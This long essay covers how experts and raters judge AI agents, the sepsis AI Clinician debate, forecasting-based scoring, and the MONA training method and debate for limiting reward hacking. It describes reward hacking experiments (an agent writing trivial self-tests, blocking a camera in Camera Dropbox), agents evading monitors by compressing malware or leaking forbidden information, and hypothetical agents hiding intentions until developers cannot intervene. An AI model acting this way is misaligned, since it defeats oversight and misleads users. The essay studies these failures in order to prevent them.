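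Citations measure influence more than quality, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores are closer together. Still, if ratings of agents follow the same pattern, an agent will learn a lot from them while its work is bad and much less once it is good.

In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

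In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how chatbots handle conversations about health, physicians judge whether a reply meets particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that most of the variation in their judgments was specific to the case, and that differences in how strict the physicians were had only a small effect.

Missing information was one of the few things that helped predict disagreement among physicians, multiplying the odds by about 2.5. If physicians would otherwise disagree about 20% of replies, that raises the figure to 39%. Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Some physicians may therefore have disagreed because they guessed differently about the missing information. If so, asking the patient would settle the disagreement. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

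### Noise, aims and beliefs

A developer can't tell from an agreement rate why experts disagree. If two doctors choose different treatments for the same patient, one may have misread the chart and would choose differently tomorrow. Averaging repeated judgements reduces this kind of noise.

The doctors may instead disagree because they have different aims. If one is trying to prolong the patient's life and the other to limit pain, each plan may be best for its aim, and survival data won't show that either doctor is wrong. Averaging their scores sets a tradeoff between longer life and less pain that nobody chose.

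Experts may also want the same outcome but disagree about which treatment will achieve it. Only this kind of disagreement shows that some expert's plan is inferior. It also gives an agent that learns from results a clear opportunity to do better than at least one of the experts.

Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the NeurIPS scores shows how hard it is to separate these causes afterwards. They treat the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as a sum of three parts:

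$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ could reflect a careless reading, a taste for theory over experiments, or a well-founded belief that the method won't work.

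A developer who plans ahead can learn more about why experts disagree. Giving an expert the same case twice, some weeks apart, shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Asking experts to forecast a definite outcome for each treatment, such as the patient's chance of being alive in 90 days, helps explain the rest. If two doctors make the same forecasts but prefer different treatments, they probably have different aims. If their forecasts differ, they have different beliefs, and results may eventually show whose were better.

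### When agreement stops measuring skill

Suppose a panel of experts is right in 90% of cases, and a developer measures an agent by how often it agrees with the panel. An agent that agrees in half of all cases is right between 40% and 60% of the time, so it is worse than the panel. An agent that agrees in 90% of cases could be right only 80% of the time, if the panel is right whenever they differ, or all of the time, if the agent is right whenever they differ.

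With these numbers, an agent that agrees with the panel 80% of the time or less can't be better than the panel. Above 80%, agreement alone doesn't show whether the agent or the panel is better. A developer who keeps rewarding agreement past that point may teach the agent the panel's mistakes, as would have happened with the faulty reference answers in physics.

The same problem affects the comparison of graders in GDPval. If the experts disagreed only because of independent mistakes, their 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time, because $0.824^2+0.176^2=0.71$. A grader that was always right would then agree with an expert 82% of the time. An automated grader that reached 71% would look like another expert. It might be as accurate as one, or it might share the experts' mistakes and make others of its own.

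### What a varied panel can notice

Experts who always agree are not necessarily right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both accepted papers according to their number of references. When mistakes are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence think it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same type of paper doesn't lose out every time.

The same argument applies to unusual actions. If each expert independently has a 10% chance of seeing the merit of the unusual Go move, the chance that at least one expert on a panel of ten sees it is $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$, but a majority would almost never see it. The panel's variety therefore helps only if the scoring rule lets one expert's opinion count.

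NeurIPS used such a rule for the papers in its 2021 experiment, accepting a paper if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw. This let in 92 papers that the conference would otherwise have rejected. Four other papers had one committee's support but failed because of such a flaw.

This rule is risky for training an agent. If each of ten experts has a 5% chance of being fooled by a bad action, the chance that at least one of them is fooled is 40%, and an agent trained on the highest mark would learn to look for such actions. I think it's better to treat one expert's enthusiasm as a reason to test the action, and to base the reward on the test result.

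### Sepsis: when nobody can run the test

In intensive care, testing an unusual action means trying it on a patient. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that some treatment strategies are associated with fewer deaths than others, but a doctor can't necessarily tell at the time which decision is better. Hindsight may not help much either. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), these treatments matter a great deal on average, but their effect on any one patient is largely unknowable.

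In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and others introduced the AI Clinician, which learned a treatment policy from the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. On records from other hospitals, its developers estimated the value of its policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. The policy recommended vasopressors almost twice as often as doctors gave them. Patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended had the lowest death rate.

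Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most versions of the model. When they rebuilt the system with slightly different data, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours when the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

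They blame this partly on the method for estimating a policy's value from old records. It gives each patient's outcome a weight, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write in its basic form as

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Each factor compares how likely the AI and the doctors were to choose the treatment that the patient got at step $t$. If the AI would always choose one particular dose, a patient who got a different dose even once has a weight of zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 19,275 patients, with an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors choose the AI's dose half the time, one patient in $2^{13}=8{,}192$ gets it at all 13 steps, which leaves about two patients to judge the AI by.

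So the method mostly uses patients whose doctors did what the AI would have done. It gives almost no weight to patients the AI would have treated differently, though they could show whether the AI has found a better treatment. Jeter and colleagues add that a policy can score better by differing from the doctors in hard cases, since the deaths in those cases then don't count against it.

Gottesman and colleagues found that the policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, which led the algorithm to recommend an approach doctors had rarely tried. When the researchers grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the training from different random starting points, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time.

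In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), the agents departed from doctors' practice in the opposite direction, consistently recommending vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them to such patients only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers say this does not mean the doctors made systematic mistakes. Some may have stopped treatment because a family asked them to, for example, and the agents' reward for survival ignores that difference in aims.

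Doctors may also have known things that the records leave out. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of the patient. If doctors give more of a drug to patients who look worse, the drug will seem to cause deaths. The low death rate among patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations has the same weakness, because those patients may have been easier to treat.

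Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* reports a more recent criticism. In a 2026 analysis, Shengpu Tang and others found that most studies of this kind over the past decade, including their own, had let later information leak into earlier decisions. Jeter and colleagues had described a related problem. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the record for that period may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an agent could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. When Tang's team corrected the timing in simulations based on clinical data, the learned policy neither raised nor lowered mortality.

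Despite these criticisms, some of the AI Clinician's departures from doctors' practice could still be insights. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The developers had said from the start that the system needed clinical trials.

Disagreement among doctors is useful here because it is the only reason the records contain more than one treatment for similar patients. If every doctor did the same thing, we couldn't use old data to evaluate the alternatives. Disagreement also makes trials easier to justify, because a trial can randomly assign patients to treatments that some doctors would have chosen anyway, rather than to one that no doctor would choose.

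### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some questions have answers that no one can ever check, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward careful answers to such questions. They divide forecasters with good track records into two separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth does best by trying to do the same.

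The researchers first tried it on questions that have answers. About 1,300 people forecast quantities for 30 June 2021, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which could win prizes for being close to the real outcome, for being close to the forecasts of an expert panel, or by lottery. The panel consisted of 17 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in an earlier tournament. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale.

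| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for predicting the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for predicting the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to predict the panel were about as accurate in their central forecasts as people who tried to predict the outcome, but did slightly worse when the researchers counted the whole range from each person's lowest forecast to the highest. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the panel was more accurate than the people predicting it, and the test doesn't show what happens when the panel is wrong.

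In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters' median estimate of total deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, but the real figure was just under 379,000. The ranking may still have been right, but the teams shared a large error despite their agreement.

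Karger and colleagues also worry about a forecaster who knows something that the others don't. If she has read an important article in a language that few people understand, she earns more by ignoring it. The same goes for a Go player who correctly puts the program's chances after G at 90% but expects the other group's median to be 50%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of $0.4^2=0.16$ for reporting 90% and none for reporting 50%.

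Their remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This should work for an article, which teammates can read once somebody has found it, but less well for an insight that most of them wouldn't accept even after hearing it. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference was usually small.

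### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask people to predict each other's answers, but use the predictions to find cases where the majority is wrong. Each person answers a question and estimates how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

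One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state, and expected nearly everyone to agree. People who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no but expected most others to say yes. As a result, "no", the correct answer, got more votes than people had predicted.

To see how the rule could work, suppose strong Go players know from experience that two out of three odd stones are mistakes. They also know that 90% of players call such a stone a mistake when it is one, and 70% call it a mistake even when it is good. The panel is rating an odd stone that is good, so 70% of them call it a mistake and 30% call it good.

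Each player treats their own impression as evidence. For those who think it is a mistake, the odds that they are right are $2\times0.9/0.7$ to 1, a probability of 72%, so they expect $0.72\times90+0.28\times70=84.4\%$ of the panel to call it a mistake. For those who think it is good, the odds that it is a mistake are $2\times0.1/0.3$ to 1, a probability of 40%, so they expect 78% to call it a mistake.

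| Player's opinion | Share of the panel | Predicted share calling it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 70% | 84.4% |
| Good | 30% | 78.0% |
| Whole panel | 100% | 82.5% |

The panel predicts that 17.5% will call the stone good, and 30% do, so the rule picks "good". A majority vote would get this wrong, and so would averaging the players' probabilities, which gives a 62% chance that the stone is a mistake. The rule works because 30% of players call a good stone good and 10% call a bad stone good. Every prediction lies between those two shares, while the actual vote is at one end of the range.

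Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

The artworks are the closest analogy to an unusual action that deserves a high mark. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so they tend to price an unfamiliar one low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The "surprisingly popular" rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

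A rater who wants an action to win could cheat by predicting that few others will like it, so Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions. The rule also needs a fair number of raters for every action, and they must have some idea how often good actions look bad. In the Go example, if players wrongly believed that 60% would call a good stone a mistake and 65% would call a bad stone a mistake, they would predict less than the actual 70%, and the rule would pick "mistake". If nobody on the panel sees the stone's merit, "good" gets no votes and can't be more popular than predicted.

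## Approving each step by foresight

An agent gets no reward for an action unless a rater sees merit in it, which protects people when the action is a trick. Some researchers therefore want to keep part of the human-level cap.

Paul Christiano, first author of the simulated backflip work, described an agent of this kind in 2014 and called it "approval-directed". It estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. TAMER had chosen its Tetris moves by almost the same rule, but Christiano was thinking of agents as clever as people. He accepted that such an agent would act only on ideas that look good both to it and to its overseer, so the less able of the two sets the limit, but he expected its mistakes to do less damage. A tired overseer who rates carelessly gets a sloppy agent, whereas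 an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem from them.

One of his examples shows that the overseer needs a full scale of marks to convey how bad a mistake would be, which a match score can't do. An agent estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and assumes the overseer knows whether it will. If she always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, the agent expects a mark of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it drives onto the bridge. If she would give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that is about to collapse, the expected mark for crossing drops to about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

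### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the training is short-sighted but the rater looks ahead. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action earns little by itself but sets up a large undeserved reward later. A student who writes his own exam could do this by setting easy questions and then answering them.

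In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\right],$$

the reward for this step plus the discounted rewards that follow. Under MONA, it pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^A$ is the rater's approval, her forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Both expressions take account of the future. In the first, the information about the future comes from what happens after the action, while in the second it comes from what the rater expects.

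The rater scores each step the agent takes without waiting to see where it leads. Training adds any immediate reward to this score, adjusts the agent's behaviour for that step alone, and then treats the next step as a new task. Farquhar and colleagues do this by cutting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes and feeding these to a standard training method. A reward at step five therefore has no effect on what the agent learns to do at step one.

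The rater doesn't have to recognise a trick for this to work. A student who sets easy exam questions is rewarded only for how useful the rater thinks those questions are, not for the easy pass that would follow. If she thinks they are even slightly less useful than good questions, he learns to write good ones.

MONA also discards the later marks that let the Go program learn G, the odd stone that the amateur marks down at first. The program instead learns B, whose merit she can see at once. Scoring each step, as in process supervision for mathematics, does not by itself remove the incentive to plan for later scores. If training adds up the step scores, the agent still gains by preparing a trick.

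An agent can still deceive the rater within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent has an incentive to make the rater think its present action will turn out well, and that MONA does not stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, says that the usual training of chatbots is already close to MONA because people rate one reply at a time. For a research agent, the developer might rate the agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Lindner would make each step as long as possible without giving the agent time to do irreversible harm. Longer steps let the agent find better strategies, but they also give it more room to trick the rater within a step.

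### Six ways to form the forecast

The method depends heavily on how the rater arrives at $r^A$. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to do this, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the Go position, where the amateur guesses that the program would win 50% of games after G.

| How the rater forms her approval | Her figure for G | What the program learns to play |
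|---|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | 40% | B |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | 50% | B |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a professional player | Perhaps 80% | G |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real | 40% | B |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | 90% | G |
| Lets the agent finish for real and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning | 90% | G |

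A rater who predicts how she would finish the task judges whether a step would help her complete it her way. This is one of the safest options, because an action is rewarded only if it would help *her*. The agent doesn't have to copy her, since she still rates B above her own move. Her rating would become a match score only if she misread the question as "is this the next step in my plan?" and gave B nothing.

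She does rule out any step that relies on a skill she lacks. Suppose she asks an agent to put 3,000 old invoices in order, and it begins by writing a program to sort them. She can't program, so if she imagines taking over at this point, the half-written program is no use to her. She would give a higher rating to opening the first invoice and reading the date. Farquhar and colleagues think this way of forming approval is probably too conservative, since evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with it and carrying it out.

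The only change in their alternative is that she predicts how useful the step will be if the *agent* does the rest, still without watching it do so. She now gives the sorting program a high mark, because she knows that the agent can program and she understands what the finished program would do. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments use it.

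The rater then needs a fairly accurate idea of what the agent can do. If she overestimates it, she may approve a first step that the agent can't follow through on, as in the cliff road example. But she can switch to this kind of forecast without causing the problem that mixing two policies creates when scores are summed, because MONA never adds points from different steps together.

Consulting a stronger forecaster raises the limit on how well the agent can perform, but the rater then has to trust someone else's reasons. For example, traders in a prediction market may notice that an agent will earn a high reward through a trick, and correctly bet on the high reward. The rater then takes the high price as a sign that the step is good and approves the trick.

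The rater could finish the task herself instead of predicting how she would finish it. This gives the same 40% for G, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it less safe because the agent could nudge her into completing a trick that she would never have planned. When they tested a version in which a fixed AI model finished the task in the rater's place, reward hacking came back.

Letting the agent finish in a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary training. In practice, simulators leave things out, so the agent at least has no reason to exploit what is missing. Using real outcomes is ordinary reinforcement learning and gives no protection.

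### An agent that writes its own tests

The exam example is close to the main experiment with MONA, in which an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, ignoring how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, with good tests that the agent never saw.

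The experiment compared ten runs of ordinary training with ten runs of MONA, using the same scores for both. Ordinary training gave the grade for the tests a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Even if the grader had halved its mark for a lazy set of tests, the agent would have lost only 0.05, less than the 0.1 it would have gained by passing one more test out of ten.

Within 300 to 400 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was writing narrower tests. One problem asked for code that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. That agent tested its code only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, ordinary training had produced outright reward hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned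 the list unchanged. A correct solution would have passed too, but it needed eight more characters and so would have scored 0.016 less.

The MONA agent wrote the correct solution. It scored lower than the ordinarily trained agent on the measure used in training, but did better on the hidden tests. Both agents had tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced using them.

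In his interview with Filan, Lindner explained why MONA didn't teach the agent to write easy tests as well. Ten copies of a correct test are still correct, so the grader could have given them full marks. He said the model did not start out writing such tests and nothing in MONA's training pushed it to begin. He also suspects that the grader gave more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks human raters would do the same and would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong. The team did not try a grader that scored correctness alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the grader's preference for thorough tests.

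Both kinds of training sometimes produced code that listed the expected answer for each test. MONA isn't meant to stop this, because it happens within one step. The length penalty removed the incentive to do it.

The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Lindner himself says that nobody would build a coding agent this way, and he considers realistic demonstrations the most important remaining work. In another experiment, on loan applications, an agent learned to pass on forbidden information without a monitor noticing under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

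### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so an honest agent scores only once. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then getting both boxes into the hole.

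Suppose the honest route takes 5 moves and the dishonest one takes 20. The honest route earns $1-0.05=0.95$ in total and the dishonest one earns $2-0.20=1.80$, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. For MONA's approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well an honest agent would do from each position. A move along the honest route then scores $-0.01+(1-0.04)=0.95$. A move in the other direction leaves six honest moves to go, so it scores $-0.01+(1-0.06)=0.93$. The agent therefore stays on the honest route, even though the score has no term for the camera.

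The gap is only 0.02, however, and a rater's forecasts could easily be off by more than that. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, training on single steps worked less reliably. They could make up for this by counting the real rewards of the next few moves and using the forecast only for what came after, much as the Go program gained by looking three moves ahead. Even with large errors, some number of moves gave good performance without reward hacking, but with more moves than that, the agent learned to block the camera.

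The agent could safely be trained to look further ahead when it needed more boxes to block the camera. A developer won't usually know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess. Looking further ahead also doesn't always help. In one of their small examples, an agent trained on single steps earns 91 points and one trained on two steps loses 91, because the path that looks better after two steps ends badly.

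MONA could also undo an agent's habit of blocking the camera. Training on single steps taught an agent that always blocked the camera to behave honestly about as quickly as it taught an untrained one.

These forecasts came from a calculation based on exactly what the designers wanted. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that calculation with a learned rater made of two simple models. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to honest play, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating. The rater's approval was the first estimate minus the second. The first two rows of the table come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the last row is Heath's best run with a learned rater.

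| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with a learned rater | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last agent had about 650 times less training than the others, so the fall from 99.9% to 11.9% may not be due to the imperfect rater. Heath attributes it to the shortage of training and warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of his settings also had only a single run. His results therefore don't show whether the learned rater would have been good enough, or whether cheating would have returned with more training.

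His rater had also learned what cheating looks like, so his test was easier than the cases MONA is meant for, where the rater has never thought of the trick.

### What outcome rewards risk

Whether a human-level ceiling is worth having depends on what agents would do without one. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents trained on measured results may become superhuman, but expects the pair's plan for controlling such agents to fail.

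He discusses their example of a fitness assistant, which earns reward partly for the user's steps. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the assistant can get a high reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise endlessly. In a real, harmless case, a program that played a boat-racing game for points learned to score well by driving in circles, on fire, without following the course.

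Developers usually deal with such behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes thinks this works well today and will keep working for a while. But it depends on developers noticing the problem and being able to step in. An agent good enough at planning would treat their intervention as an obstacle to plan around, like a person who packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. It might behave well until developers could no longer stop it.

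The paint shaker example follows directly from how the reward defines a step. The prediction about agents that hide their intentions concerns systems more capable than those of 2025, and Byrnes doesn't test it. But the test-writing experiment supports a modest version of his point, because a developer who looked only at the training scores would have thought the cheating agent was better and found nothing to fix.

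Training against a monitor can make this worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing people malicious software. The developer adds a penalty whenever a scanner catches the code. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves only the infections it can't cure. Under MONA, if compressing and sending are separate steps, avoiding the penalty when sending doesn't increase the reward for compressing. The rater sees no particular use in compressing the file, so the agent has no reason to learn to do it.

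MONA would probably stop the fitness assistant from learning the paint shaker trick, since few raters would see how taking off the user's tracker improves their fitness. It protects less against an agent that has picked up its own aims some other way. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive in training to learn tricks that take many steps, but can't guarantee that an agent won't attempt one.

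### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo argued against short-sighted training in 2020, before MONA existed. One of his objections is that it leaves the rater with the hardest part of the work, which is judging each step. Suppose an agent emails a possible customer. In ordinary training the developer can wait and reward the agent when a friendly reply arrives, but in short-sighted training somebody has to decide straight away whether the email was good. Ngo thought that people find outcomes much easier to judge than steps, especially when they want an agent to discover new strategies. He asked how anyone could train a program to play Go at a superhuman level this way without benefiting greatly from seeing the results.

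Defenders replied that somebody has to forecast anyway when results take decades. They also thought that errors in approval do less harm than errors in a reward. A person rating each turn of the racing boat would not have approved driving in circles, whereas the designers of the score had never considered it. Ngo answered that a person watching the whole race could also have withheld the reward. This makes the comparison less clear, since some of the advantage comes from having a person pay attention at every step.

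He also argued that approval can bring back tricks that take many steps. In a version of Ngo's example that Filan puts to Lindner, an AI is writing a book. The rater reads the first paragraph, expects the finished book to sell well and gives a high mark. She doesn't foresee that it will sell because it is clever propaganda for AI. By marking the paragraph on her forecast, she has rewarded the first step of a plan to manipulate readers, even though training used no reward from later steps.

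Lindner agrees that such a plan could be the best possible policy under MONA, but he doubts that training would find it, because each preparatory step would have to look at least as good to the rater as an honest one. Filan replies that the danger is a rater who correctly predicts the high reward without understanding how the agent would get it. A rater who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step, and one who sees how the agent would get it will object.

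Lindner thinks this is rare when a person imagines the future herself, but he accepts that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan adds the case of an agent that hands its task to a company known for getting results. The rater may correctly predict that the company will deliver without knowing what it will do. Lindner says that approving a step on such grounds brings the outcome reward in early, and that his team has no general way to prevent this. The objection doesn't defeat MONA, but it means that a rater should approve a step only if she understands how it would help, which further lowers the ceiling on the agent's performance.

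Ngo's remaining point was that an agent may think far ahead even if its training doesn't. MONA's authors agree.

### How high the ceiling might be

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA could produce strongly superhuman agents, but that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn under it, because the move relied on foresight that surprised people. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks they may be too pessimistic about the move. Lee Sedol thought for a long time when he came back to the board, and the commentators seemed to like the move more after looking at it. A top professional of the time might have rated it fairly well. Filan sees a harder case in some of the new openings that programs discovered, which look bad until one has played them out for perhaps ten moves.

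Lindner expects some exceptional moves to stay out of the program's reach, but thinks it could still become significantly better than any human. He bases this on his work with students, whose research proposals he can often recognise as excellent though he would never have thought of them. But Si and colleagues found that reviewers overrated the AI's research ideas until somebody had carried them out. An agent trained on Lindner's approval might therefore become better than he is at proposing research, or merely better at writing proposals he likes.

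To help settle this, Filan suggests taking a Go program that plays like a strong amateur and using its estimates of who is winning as the approval for training a new program. Go games have an undisputed result, so researchers could directly measure how far the new program can surpass the old one. Lindner likes the idea and says open-source versions of AlphaGo make it feasible.

Other methods also hold an agent back on purpose. One penalises it for straying from human behaviour, as with the Diplomacy agent, but Farquhar and colleagues object that an action's distance from normal behaviour is a poor measure of its danger. Another, the "quantilizer", aims for a good result rather than the best possible one, such as a result better than 90% of what a reference policy would achieve, on the assumption that the very highest scores probably come from cheating. However, it is hard to know at what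 score cheating starts. Lindner thinks neither quantilizers nor MONA is clearly better and would like to see them compared.

Accepting the performance ceiling of any of these methods is worthwhile only if unfamiliar strategies are dangerous enough. Suppose that one in a hundred of the strategies that only outcome rewards would teach is a disguised trick, and the rest are real improvements of equal value. Giving them all up is worthwhile if the trick does more than 99 times as much harm as one improvement does good. In Go, winning is exactly what the designers want, so there are no such tricks and the ceiling only limits how well the agent can play. At the particle collider, a single mistake could outweigh years of slightly better steering. For most tasks, the share of tricks is hard to estimate because developers fail to notice the disguised ones.

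In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring instead. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them. Their general advice assumed that agents were weak enough, and the stakes low enough, for people to find and fix reward hacking before it did serious damage, so it applies less as agents grow more capable.

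## Helping the rater see why an unfamiliar action is good

The amateur marks G down because she guesses that the program would win only 50% of games after it. Suppose the program shows her how it would continue, and she raises her guess to 80%. Under the signed value score, G rises from −0.10 to +0.20, which beats B's +0.10, so the program learns to play G. Under a match score, G still gets nothing, because she couldn't follow G up herself and K is still the move in her own plan. The capped shortfall score raises G only to zero, where it ties with K and B.

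Explaining an action therefore raises the ceiling only if the rater scores the action's value. But a good explanation can also make a bad move look good. Suppose a move wins only 30% of games, but a cleverly chosen line of play raises her estimate to 85%. The program then learns to play that move instead of G. An agent trained on her ratings is rewarded for persuading her, whether or not it is right. Help is useful only if it raises her estimates of good actions more than her estimates of bad ones, and this is the main thing to look for in experiments on scalable oversight.

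### Settling a long plan at one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI models argue in front of a human judge. Each model answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

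"AI Safety via Debate" uses Go as one example. If a strong program shows us a move, we can't judge it unless we play about as well as the program does. But a second copy of the program can show its best reply, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score. The novice could see the move win this way without understanding it.

One finished game is weak evidence, though. If the two copies play out G once and B once, G wins and B loses 27% of the time, the reverse happens 7% of the time, and otherwise the two results are the same. She would need to see several games before she could estimate numerically how good G is.

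Most plans are harder to play out than a game of Go, but a debate can skip nearly all of the steps. Suppose Alice, one of the models, claims that a plan of 1,024 steps ends well. She must also describe the situation after 512 steps. If her claim about the end is false, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob, the other model, says which. Alice then describes the situation at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge only has to check that one.

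We can write the judge as a function $H$ that returns 1 if she accepts a claim. When she rates one explained answer $x$ to a question $q$, the agent succeeds if

$$\exists x:\ H(q,x)=1,$$

that is, if some explanation convinces her. When an opponent can reply with $y$, the agent needs an answer that survives every reply:

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

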